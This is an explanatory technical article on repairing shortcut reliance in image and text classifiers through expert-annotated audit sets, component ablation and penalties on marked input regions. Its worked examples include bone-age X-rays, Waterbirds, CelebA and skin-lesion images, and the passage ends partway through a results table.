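# Correcting neural networks with expert-annotated audit sets and component isolation

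## What audit-based correction is and the terms it needs

Audit-based correction is a way to repair a trained neural network. Experts in the task annotate a small set of examples that exposes an error. Engineers then look for the parts of the network that produce the error, change them, and check that the error is gone and nothing else has broken.

Networks that estimate bone age provide an example of the kind of error to be corrected. Radiologists judge a child's bone age by comparing a hand X-ray with the reference images in an atlas, and use the gap between bone age and real age to diagnose growth disorders, according to *SIMBA* (2020), a paper on automating the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to sort such X-rays into five classes, from infancy to post-puberty. For some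 networks, they first pasted a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", onto every training image of the pre-puberty class. These networks learned to rely on the tag. To confirm this, the researchers added the tag to images that a network had put in other classes and counted how often its answer changed to "pre-puberty". They counted a network as reliant on the tag only if this happened more than 85% of the time.

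They planted that fault, but similar ones also arise by accident. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) found one in a public collection of children's hand X-rays. Radiologists lay a lead "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The images are scaled so that all hands appear a similar size, which makes the "L" look bigger next to a younger child's hand. A network can therefore estimate age from the size of the letter.

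The tag and the "L" are both shortcuts: cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, gives a definition that one can compute. Take data from two hospitals, and measure in each how strongly the cue $z$ correlates with the label $y$. The cue is a shortcut if

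$$|\mathrm{corr}(z_1, y_1) - \mathrm{corr}(z_2, y_2)| \ge \tau,$$

where the subscripts stand for the hospitals and $\tau$ is a tolerance that the user sets. If a tag correlates with pneumonia at 0.8 in one hospital and at 0 in another that uses no tags, it fails the test. The definition has gaps, and Adebayo calls it no panacea. A marker that both hospitals use in the same way would pass, and a genuine symptom could fail if the two hospitals treat different patients. For this reason Adebayo and colleagues leave the final verdict on any cue to someone who knows the field.

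### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the fault

Suppose that a hospital tags nearly all its pre-puberty X-rays and almost no others. Two networks sort its images into "pre-puberty" and "older". Network A uses the bones, while network B uses the tag.

| Group | Test images | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-puberty, tag | 190 | 184 | 190 |
| Pre-puberty, no tag | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Older, no tag | 790 | 765 | 788 |
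| Older, tag | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| All images | 1,000 | 967 (96.7%) | 980 (98.0%) |
| Worst group | | 90% | 10% |

Anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick B. The tag and the bones point to different answers in only 20 of the thousand images, so B loses 1.6 points by failing on those and gains 2.9 points on the rest. Collecting more images from the same hospital would not help, since the proportion of conflicting images would be the same.

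Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst, and here it immediately distinguishes the two networks. But computing it requires someone to suspect the tag and divide the images by it, and even the rare groups must contain images. If the hospital had tagged every pre-puberty X-ray and no others, the second and fourth rows would be empty, and no statistic computed from its data could distinguish A from B. The missing cases would have to come from another hospital or from deliberate editing, such as pasting the tag onto older children's X-rays. Accuracy is also noisy in small groups, since each image in a group of ten changes it by ten percentage points.

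In Adebayo's own bone-age experiment, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 21.6%, roughly what random guessing among five classes would score.

### The parts of a network and how to switch them off

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of steps called layers. An X-ray enters as a grid of brightness values, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list for the next layer. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, usually with negative results set to zero. The multipliers in these sums are called weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every image. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they differ from image to image.

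A component is any part of the network that one can change on its own, such as a single weight or a neuron (the unit that computes one activation). Image networks also have convolution filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the picture and respond to one pattern wherever it occurs. Many language networks have attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's.

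Ablation means switching a component off, for example by setting its weights or its output to zero, and running the network again. If switching off a filter in the bone-age network stops the tag from changing its answers, and other answers stay the same, that filter carried information about the tag and little else. If every answer gets worse, the filter also contributed to correct answers. Testing millions of weights one by one would take too long, so researchers often begin with an attribution score, an estimate of how much a component or a part of the input contributes to an output. They can then test the estimate with an ablation.

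A concept is any property that a reviewer can name, such as the presence of a tag in an image. Often no single neuron represents the concept a reviewer cares about. A layer's activations for an image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. If images with a tag lie to one side of those without, an arrow from the second group to the first marks a direction for the concept "tag". Pahde and colleagues find such directions by training a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations.

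A layer with two neurons can show how to ablate a direction. Let the tag direction be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let an image produce the activations (5, 10). The amount of "tag" in these activations is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 times the tag direction leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which contains no "tag". Both neurons changed but neither is zero, so whatever else they encode partly survives. A "tag" amount of zero may be abnormal for the layers that follow, so one of the methods that Pahde and colleagues test instead sets the amount to its average over images without the cue.

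### The procedure in order

The reviewer is the person who judges the network's behaviour, usually an expert in the task rather than in machine learning. For the bone-age network, the reviewer would be a radiologist.

1. Choose the examples. The reviewer and the engineers assemble an audit set, a small set of examples kept apart from the training data. The audit sets in Adebayo's thesis held between 25 and 150 examples, while the bone-age network had 12,282 training images. A sample of the training images themselves would be useless, because the network already agrees with them. People decide here which failures to look for, and whether the errors they have collected belong together. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, ask that the errors in a group be "wrong for the same reason". Their example is a hip-fracture network that moves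 to a new hospital and fails on some images because of a scanner's signature and on others because of unfamiliar patients. Those are two faults, and one repair is unlikely to cure both.

2. Annotate them. The reviewer records the right answer for each example and what ought to have counted towards it. On a tagged X-ray of a sixteen-year-old, the finger joints and the wrist matter and the tag does not. This step depends most on human judgement. It yields the flagged behaviour, meaning the error or unwanted reliance that the reviewer wants removed, and two lists: target examples, whose outcome the correction should change, and reference examples, whose outcome it should leave alone.

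3. Isolate the components. Software takes the two lists and searches for components whose change alters the flagged behaviour and little else. The result is a list of filters, weights or directions. A reviewer who can see what these respond to may strike one off, for instance a filter that responds to the tag and also to the edges of bones.

4. Correct the network. Engineers switch the listed components off, edit them, or retrain them and leave the rest alone. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy elsewhere the repair may cost.

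5. Check the result. The corrected network goes back to the reviewer with its answers on examples that played no part in the earlier steps. The reviewer looks at whether the flagged behaviour has gone, at worst-group accuracy, and at collateral damage, that is, outputs that were right before the correction and wrong after it. Then the reviewer accepts the network or sends it back to an earlier step.

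Some methods leave out the third step, isolating the components responsible for a shortcut. *Reveal to Revise* describes a four-stage cycle: reveal a shortcut, label the affected images and locate the cue in them, correct the network, and evaluate it again. Pahde and colleagues corrected a skin-lesion network by retraining its last layers with a penalty for relying on the cue, without searching for the components responsible. They ran the cycle three times, first for skin-marker ink, then for band-aids and then for rulers. The share of attribution that fell on band-aids dropped from 45.5% to 15.7%, and on rulers from 24.2% to 8.5%, while accuracy on the ordinary test images went from 80.1% to 79.9%. Correcting for one cue also affected the others. Correcting for ink alone lowered the band-aid share to 35.0%, and the last round, for rulers, pushed the ink share back up from 12.8% to 14.6%.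 Given these results, component isolation needs evidence that it adds something beyond a penalty on the output side.

### The datasets that recur

Most studies of correction use the same few public datasets, because each has a known shortcut.

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds from one collection onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is the shortcut, since most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

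CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues use, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender because few of the blond people are men. Blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 images. The groups are again the four combinations, here of hair color and gender.

Ordinary training on these two sets produces the same pattern as the invented table. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. On the training images, even the worst group scored at least 99.9%, because the networks had memorised the exceptions. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) later reported worst-group accuracies of 70.7% on Waterbirds and 44.9% on CelebA.

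The baseline therefore varies widely. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, stopping ordinary training early lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 6.7%, although average accuracy was still 93.8%. A claim that a correction "raises worst-group accuracy to 85%" means little without the baseline from the same study. Accuracy can also vary within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one otherwise strong method lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in the smallest Waterbirds group changed. The same paper includes a version of Waterbirds that corrects labeling mistakes in the original.

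*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), the text dataset of the four, contains 397,340 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. A classifier must predict each person's occupation from their biography, with the first sentence removed because it states the occupation. The shortcut is gender, which the researchers infer from pronouns, and the groups are the combinations of occupation and gender. For each occupation, they measure the difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the classifier predicts correctly. Surgeons are the usual example. A classifier in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) recognised them more often from biographies with "he" than from those with "she".

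Deleting names and pronouns narrows these gaps but doesn't close them. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' neural network, it lowered the correlation between an occupation's gap and its proportion of women only from 0.82 to 0.74. Other words evidently also indicate gender, so disabling whatever detects "she" may leave much of the reliance on gender in place.

The ISIC photographs show skin lesions, and the task is to classify the lesion, above all to recognise melanoma. The shortcuts are band-aids, rulers and ink from skin markers that doctors leave in the picture. The dataset has no ready-made groups like those of Waterbirds, so researchers compare images with and without the object. Pahde and colleagues cropped band-aids out of some photographs and pasted them into clean ones, and the accuracy of one network fell from 80.1% to 71.5%. They point out that part of the drop may not come from reliance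 on the shortcut, because a pasted band-aid can cover the lesion.

### Where the method came from

The idea of correcting a model from a few expert-checked cases predates its use on deep networks. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) starts with a small set of items whose labels an expert has verified. Its algorithm, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model agree with those items, and the expert then reviews the changes. Because DUTI repairs wrong labels, it can't help in the bone-age case, where every label is correct and the problem is which part of the image the network uses.

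Between 2020 and 2022 several groups, including David Bau's and Shibani Santurkar's, used model editing to locate an unwanted association inside a trained network and overwrite it with a small change to the weights. Others soon applied the method to large language models.

Adebayo's September 2022 thesis extended DUTI to deep networks and to shortcuts with a method he called model guiding. An expert annotates an audit set with the correct answers and the features that should matter. To make those annotations usable, Adebayo first converts the network into one that reaches its answer through concepts the expert has named, then updates it to match the audit set. In the bone-age experiment, model guiding raised worst-group accuracy from 21.6% to 73.0%.

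## Finding failures and choosing the examples to review

A radiologist who already suspects that the model relies on the hospital tag can build an audit set from X-rays where the tag and the bones suggest different answers. Finding a fault that nobody has identified yet is harder. Reviewers can't look through thousands of images hoping to notice one, so they have to narrow the search. They can sort the examples, group them, write new ones, or test short descriptions of what goes wrong.

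### Sorting the examples

The obvious first step is to run the network on labeled images held out from training and look at its worst errors. This exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on some of those images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

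A reviewer who suspects that the network relies on a cue can sort the examples by the cue's strength instead, for example by the amount of "tag" in a layer's activations. A network that relies on the tag should fail on the older children's X-rays with the most "tag" and on the pre-puberty X-rays with the least.

When reviewers don't already suspect a particular shortcut, the network's scores can help them find one. People often study what a network has learned about a class by looking at the images that score highest for it. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, show that these images can hide a shortcut. They trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts in images where squares tended to be on the left. The six images with the highest "square" scores were all large squares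 and gave no sign that position mattered. Six images with scores near zero were more revealing, because three showed other shapes on the left and others showed squares elsewhere in the picture. Images that score just above zero tend to be members of the class that lack the cue, and those just below zero tend to be non-members that have it.

The MID method keeps only these middling images for each class. It removes those whose labels look wrong and clusters the rest by their activations in the second-to-last layer. A person then looks at a few images from each cluster. On CelebA, this produced three clusters: people with hair between brown and blond, pictures with poor lighting or other oddities, and blond people with short hair or other features that the network associated with men. Only the last cluster exposes a shortcut, and a person had to identify it. Retraining the final layer on balanced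 data from the clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.4% to 90.9%.

### Grouping the examples into slices

A slice is a group of examples that have something in common, and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a network does badly. Many tools cluster images by their activations, but this can miss rare groups. When O'Mahony and colleagues clustered all of CelebA without first selecting the images with middling scores, they found no clusters that reflected the shortcut.

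Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, group images by what the network used in them. Their system works in four steps.

1. An attribution method called GradCAM estimates how much each region of an image contributed to the answer. The system averages the activations from all regions using these estimates as weights, so the result mostly describes the regions that mattered.
2. It places the images on a plane according to these averages and clusters them, adding clusters until the images in each are sufficiently alike.
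3. For each cluster it synthesises a picture that produces similar activations, and it arranges the pictures in a mosaic. The user can also open a cluster to see the original images with heat maps.
4. The user marks a cluster as relying on the right feature or on a wrong one. The system then estimates, from how close the other clusters are, how likely each is to have the same problem.

Ten machine-learning experts tried the system. One of their networks recognised gray hair in CelebA with 98% accuracy. It classified every image in some clusters correctly, but heat maps showed that it was using the mouth and eyes. Sorting by error would have missed those clusters. In another cluster, where accuracy was 72%, it was using the background. The experts also found mislabelled images. On Waterbirds, they marked six clusters. Xuan and colleagues then added noise to the regions that the network had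 wrongly used, both in those clusters and in similar ones that the system had flagged, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4%.

These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that reviewers can find unknown faults. The experts knew that a Waterbirds network was likely to rely on backgrounds and pretended not to know. The study had no comparison group working without the tool, and the questionnaire recorded opinions. Eight of the ten strongly agreed that the system helps to validate models.

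A cluster can also look meaningful without revealing a real weakness in the network. According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), most earlier evaluations with people never checked whether the network did worse on the group a person described. That study asked people to describe each cluster and then tested their descriptions. A reviewer can do the same by collecting new images that fit a description and measuring the network's accuracy on them.

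Newer tools try to make the slices easier to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with networks that compute named concepts before giving an answer. It separates slices where the network gets a concept wrong from slices where it gets the concepts right but their combination is rare. The two probably need different audit examples, since the second needs more cases of the rare combination. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that looks for concepts that recur in the moments a classifier relied on, for a person to audit. In one case, the method exposed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause.

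### Writing new test cases

If the existing data contain no example where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, someone has to make one. AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, does this for networks that process text. The user writes a few test sentences on a topic and says what the network should do with each. A large language model then writes many similar ones, and the software runs them all through the network under test and ranks the most likely failures first. The user keeps the real failures and discards sentences whose right answer is unclear. The language model uses the failures the user kept as examples for its next batch, so later tests focus more closely on the network's weakness. After some rounds, the user fine-tunes the network on the failures and repeats the process, because the fix may have caused new failures.

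In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests patterns on which an object detector might fail, and a second model that handles both images and text searches real images for regions that match those patterns.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a version with generated images. A person sees an original next to an altered copy and chooses whether to add the copy to the training data or discard it. For example, if pasting a tag onto an older child's X-ray changes the network's answer, the person can see the fault by comparing the two images. In most of the experiments, a second network trained without the shortcut made these choices instead of a person. The researchers also included a "teacher" that accepted or discarded images at random, to check that any improvement came from the judgements rather than from having more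 images.

### Describing a failure in a sentence

In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked whether people with no training in machine learning could name a network's fault themselves. Their web interface shows validation images from one class, with correctly classified images on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

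The system then tests the phrase. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers in a shared space, so that a picture of a forest lies near the word "forest". Images whose similarity to the phrase exceeds a threshold count as containing the thing described. The user sees the images divided in this way, along with an error score:

$$\text{error score} = 2 \times (\mathrm{Acc} - 0.5),$$

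where Acc is how accurately the phrase separates wrong answers from right ones, with equal weight on both, at the best threshold. Suppose that "forest" matches 8 of 10 images that the network got wrong and 4 of 40 that it got right. Then Acc is the average of 80% and 90%, or 0.85, and the score is 0.7. A useless phrase scores 0 and a perfect one 1. The user can try as many phrases as they like.

The chosen phrase next divides the training images of that class into those above the threshold, $D_>$, and those below it, $D_<$. The system retrains the network's last layer to minimise

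$$\max\big(L(D_>),\, L(D_<)\big),$$

where $L$ is the average loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Only the worse half counts at each step, so the network gains nothing by improving on waterbirds over water while it neglects waterbirds in forests. The training images and their labels stay the same, and only their weights in the calculation change.

The 26 participants were recruited online. They were native English speakers with some programming experience, and they spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. Many wrote "forest" or "trees" for Waterbirds and "men" for CelebA. Some noticed that the network often misclassified people in CelebA with "dirty blonde" or bleached hair, a problem the researchers had not known about. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

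| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% (96.0%) | 31.1% (95.4%) |
| Equal weight for each class | 48.6% (95.2%) | 65.8% (93.4%) |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% (84.1%) | 83.7% (93.2%) |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% (90.7%) | 88.8% (92.9%) |
| Group DRO | 81.3% (88.1%) | 89.2% (91.8%) |

With a few words, the best participant matched Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which needs to know the group of every training image. The average participant did less well. On Waterbirds, they gained 6 points of worst-group accuracy but lost 12 points of average accuracy. On CelebA, giving both hair colors equal weight alone accounts for about two thirds of their gain over ordinary training. The figures also come from each participant's best-performing phrase. If that means the phrase with the highest worst-group accuracy, they overstate what a user could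 expect, because a user without group labels could choose only by the error score.

Lee and colleagues then used the interface themselves on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They excluded classes on which the network was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For the remaining classes, software captioned the images and suggested keywords, and the researchers worked through the 100 most promising classes. They found 31 subgroups on which the network did badly. For instance, the network recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars, and it had trouble with weasels in snow and academic gowns in crowds. Retraining raised average accuracy on these subgroups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

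An automatic method, Bias-to-Text, did worse on the same classes. Its top keywords often just described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. The network was already 45.2% accurate on the subgroups these keywords picked out, and retraining on those subgroups lowered its accuracy to 44.3%. Human judgement evidently helped here, though the people judging were researchers who had built the tool.

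Clarify can't find faults that are hard to describe in a few words. Some participants noticed only large, obvious objects, and others wrote phrases too vague to use. The method also depends on CLIP, which was trained on little medical imagery, so a radiologist's phrase about growth plates in a child's wrist might match nothing useful.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

In this field, an explanation is any output meant to show why a network gave its answer. User studies suggest that explanations are often less useful to reviewers than one would expect from cases where the fault seems obvious, such as a heat map that highlights a hospital tag.

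Adebayo asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, each with a network's predicted breed and a heat map, and rated how ready the network was to be sold on a scale from 1 to 5. One network had trained on images in which each breed always had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees. This network was right 99.1% of the time on test images with the same backgrounds, while a normal network scored 91.0%.

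The testers approved the normal network and rejected the networks with scrambled weights or random training labels, whose predictions were right only about one time in ten. They based these decisions mostly on the predicted breeds. Their ratings of the network that had learned from backgrounds varied too widely to give a clear verdict. Its predictions were nearly all correct, so the only evidence against it was in the heat maps.

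The ICLR 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people and told only some of them that the network might rely on an irrelevant cue. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. Besides heat maps, there were concept scores, which estimate how much a class depends on a concept that someone has named in advance, and lists of the training images with the most influence on an answer. These are the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend:

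| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people indifferent to the faulty network instead of approving of it, but did not lead them to reject it. A warning alone did not help either. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the network, and those scores are available only if someone has thought of the cue beforehand.

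Heat maps also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored heat maps of tagged bone-age X-rays by their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Heat maps from networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the heat-map method, but those from networks that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for. They advise using explanations to confirm a suspicion, by generating them for images that contain the suspected cue and for the class associated with it.

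Bad explanations can also do harm. In experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw uninformative explanations predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw none.

Other user studies from 2025 mostly test something easier than whether a reviewer can discover an unknown fault. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers judged whether generated pictures matched what a classifier was attending to. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants reviewed a network's concepts one at a time and marked those that seemed irrelevant. The instructions had already explained shortcuts, using the example of a network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

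People using Clarify found faults in under three minutes and the quality testers did not, most likely because of the images each group saw. Clarify's users saw waterbirds that the network had misclassified next to waterbirds that it had classified correctly, whereas the testers saw dogs only on the backgrounds that the network had learned. Clarify's users also had the narrower task of describing what the errors had in common, and a score that immediately showed whether a guess was good. The studies differ in too many ways to prove this explanation, but finding images that break the usual pattern seems more useful to a reviewer with limited time than a better heat map. AttributionScanner is a partial exception, since its users did find faults behind correct answers, but they saw heat maps for whole groups of similar images.

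### Composing and splitting the set

However the candidates are found, the audit set needs examples that the network gets wrong. The network would learn almost nothing from copies of training images, which it already gets right. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient on the correct class's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. The gradient's size is 0.001 for a memorised image with $p = 0.999$, but 0.9, or 900 times as large, for an image the network gets badly wrong, with $p = 0.1$.

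Errors alone are not enough, though. Suppose that the set contains only tagged X-rays of older children. The network could get them all right by learning that a tag means "older", which replaces one shortcut with its opposite. A set that rules this out has all four combinations:

- older children with a tag and pre-puberty children without one, which a network that relies on the tag gets wrong (the target examples);
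- pre-puberty children with a tag and older children without one, which it gets right (the reference examples).

The reference examples also help locate the fault. A filter that is active on every hand X-ray will also be active on the failures, and only a comparison with the successes shows that the filter is unrelated to the tag. Someone should check each example's label before adding it to the audit set, because the images that are hardest for a network include many mislabeled ones.

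The reviewer then divides the set before anyone starts the correction. With 120 X-rays, 30 of each combination, a reasonable split would be 60 for making the correction, 20 for choosing settings such as its strength, and 40 for the final check, with equal numbers of each combination in every part. All images of one child belong in the same part, as do an edited X-ray and its original. Otherwise the network could pass the final check by recognising a hand from one of the other parts.

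Images chosen because one network failed on them will make almost any retrained network look better, since some of those failures happened by chance. This may have inflated the ImageNet result, because Lee and colleagues found their subgroups in the validation set and measured the improvement on the same set. It is safer to fill the final part with images chosen without regard to the network's errors, ideally from another hospital, even though so few images give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a reviewer sends a network back for more work based on its results on these images, the next version needs fresh ones, as the old ones have influenced the correction.

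## Annotating the audit set

A reviewer's annotation of an example can be a single word or a whole form, and fuller notes allow more kinds of correction.

### What a reviewer can write down

The table shows five kinds of annotation for a tagged X-ray of a sixteen-year-old, ordered roughly from quickest to slowest to write. Confidence takes only a second to write, but it comes last because it qualifies all the annotations above it.

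| Annotation | Example | Correction it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | "Late puberty" | Retraining on the example, or searching for components that change the answer |
| Reason | "The network used the hospital tag" | Finding or generating similar cases and giving them more weight |
| Marked region or phrase | An outline around the tag | Penalising the network for using what lies inside the outline |
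| Concept values and importance | Tag: present, 0; growth plates: nearly closed, +1 | Changing how much each concept contributes to the answer |
| Confidence | 0.9 | Giving doubtful annotations less influence |

In some deployed systems, labeling takes no extra work because a supervisor's intervention serves as the label. But a label doesn't record why an answer was right or wrong. If the network classifies a young child's X-ray correctly because of the tag, the label doesn't reveal that it relied on the tag. A written reason does, and Clarify could divide the training images using just a word such as "forest". An outline adds the cue's position, so engineers can also cut the cue out or paste it onto other images. In a biography, the reviewer would mark words such as "she" instead. Concept values take the longest because the reviewer has to fill in several fields for each example, but they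 also cover properties that have no single place in the input, such as a person's income.

### One record from a lending task

Adebayo illustrates the most complete kind of annotation with a network that reads a credit report and sets a credit limit. The reviewer lists the concepts that should matter and fills in a record for each person in the audit set. The example doesn't specify the limit or the confidence, so suppose they are $8,000 and 0.8.

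| Field | Value | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | +1 |
| Assets | $100,000 | +1 |
| Credit score | 650 | +1 |
| Education | College | 0 |
| Correct credit limit | $8,000 | |
| Confidence | 0.8 | |

A mark of +1 means that the concept should raise this person's limit, −1 that it should lower it, and 0 that it should make no difference. The correct limit is enough to expose the error if the network offers $2,000, but if it offers $8,000 and relies on the college degree, only the 0 beside "education" exposes the error. The values help software find income and the other concepts in the network's activations, so that a later update can make the network rely on them as the marks specify. In that update, an error on this person's limit counts 80% as much as it would at full confidence.

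Adebayo also imagines an audit as a conversation. A network sets someone's limit at 2,000 and ranks zip code as the most important feature. The auditor objects that zip code should not matter, and the updated network raises it to 10,000. A reviewer making the same objection in a record would have to list zip code and give it a 0, so the list needs to include suspected shortcuts as well as legitimate concepts.

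The marks are coarse, so income and assets both get +1 even if income should count ten times as much. But if the same concepts matter in the same way for everyone, the reviewer can set the marks once for the whole audit set.

### Penalising the use of marked regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned marked regions into a training penalty. They measure a network's sensitivity by its input gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if one input, such as a pixel's brightness, changed slightly. Training then minimises a loss with three terms:

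$$\text{loss} = R + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 W.$$

$R$, the "right answers" term, is the cross-entropy. It adds up $-\log p$ over the examples, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. $W$ is the sum of the squared weights and discourages large ones. The two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties. $S$, the "right reasons" term, uses the reviewer's marks:

$$S=\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^{2},\qquad g_{nd}=\sum_{c}\frac{\partial \log p_c(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}.$$

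Here $x_{nd}$ is input $d$ of example $n$, and $p_c(x_n)$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$ for that example. The derivative $g_{nd}$ measures the network's sensitivity to that input. The reviewer supplies $A$, a mask in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose $\lambda_1$ is 1,000 and the derivative for one pixel of the tag is 0.05. That pixel adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the loss, about as much as predicting the correct class with a probability of 8%. The same derivative for a pixel on a finger joint adds nothing, because $A$ is 0 for that pixel.

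Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to irrelevant inputs instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones. A network that assigns its answer a high probability may respond very little to small changes anywhere, even on the bones, and nobody knows in advance how large its response should be.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, while in the test images it was random. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as this kind of network reached on digits without squares. The penalty also works on tables. The researchers added measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumors so that the flower measurements predicted the diagnosis, and accuracy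 fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test data. After they marked those columns as irrelevant in every row, removing them made almost no difference.

Validation accuracy is an unreliable guide for choosing $\lambda_1$ when the validation images share the shortcut, because using the shortcut raises a network's score. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal. Being wrong by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a far larger value the network did no better than guessing.

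The number of masks matters too, since audit sets are small. In a test with tiny colored images, it took about 1,000 masks, 5% of the data, to move a network from one rule to another. When every training batch included some masked examples, 50 masks were enough.

The penalty covers only small changes to the input, so a network may hardly react to a slightly brighter tag and still change its answer when the tag disappears. It also misses cues that are spread over the whole image, such as blur or a scanner's characteristic noise, because reviewers can't outline them.

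### Marking less by hand

Outlining the same tag on a hundred X-rays is tedious, and a radiologist's time is expensive. Software can save effort by drawing the outlines. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepFuse, which looks for images where a heat map overlaps with an object that should not affect the classification, such as a snowboard in a photograph that a network is classifying by gender. DeepFuse suggests a boundary that leaves out the object, and the user confirms it. All 12 engineers who tried DeepFuse over two days produced a more accurate classifier than existing techniques did.

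Ross and colleagues also have a version without masks. They train a network, find the inputs it is most sensitive to, train a second network with a penalty on sensitivity to those inputs, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the trained networks. On the digits, one extra round restored normal accuracy, though some later networks relied on the squares again.

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents LVLM-VA, a method that needs only a short description of each class. A vision-language model uses these descriptions to make a mask for each image.

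1. The system selects the training images on which the network is most certain, on the assumption that shortcuts make for easy answers. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the selected images contained a hospital tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones.
2. It computes how much each pixel raised the score of the chosen class. It then groups the pixels with positive contributions into a few regions by their position.
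3. The model, in a role called the Critic, receives the image, a map of the regions, the correct label and the expert's description. It assesses whether each region covers something relevant to the class.
4. In a second role, the Judge, a model converts each assessment into a yes or no. Examples of human verdicts in its instructions let the expert influence where it draws the line.
5. The irrelevant regions become the mask $A$, and the system retrains the network with Ross and colleagues' loss. It mixes in ordinary training images so that the network doesn't forget what it had learned correctly.

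In the knee test, the network had to recognise arthritis. Half of the healthy knees in the training images had a tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. Koebler and colleagues made masks for 256 images and compared three models in the roles of Critic and Judge:

| Model | Flagged regions that contained part of the tag | Average gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
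| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

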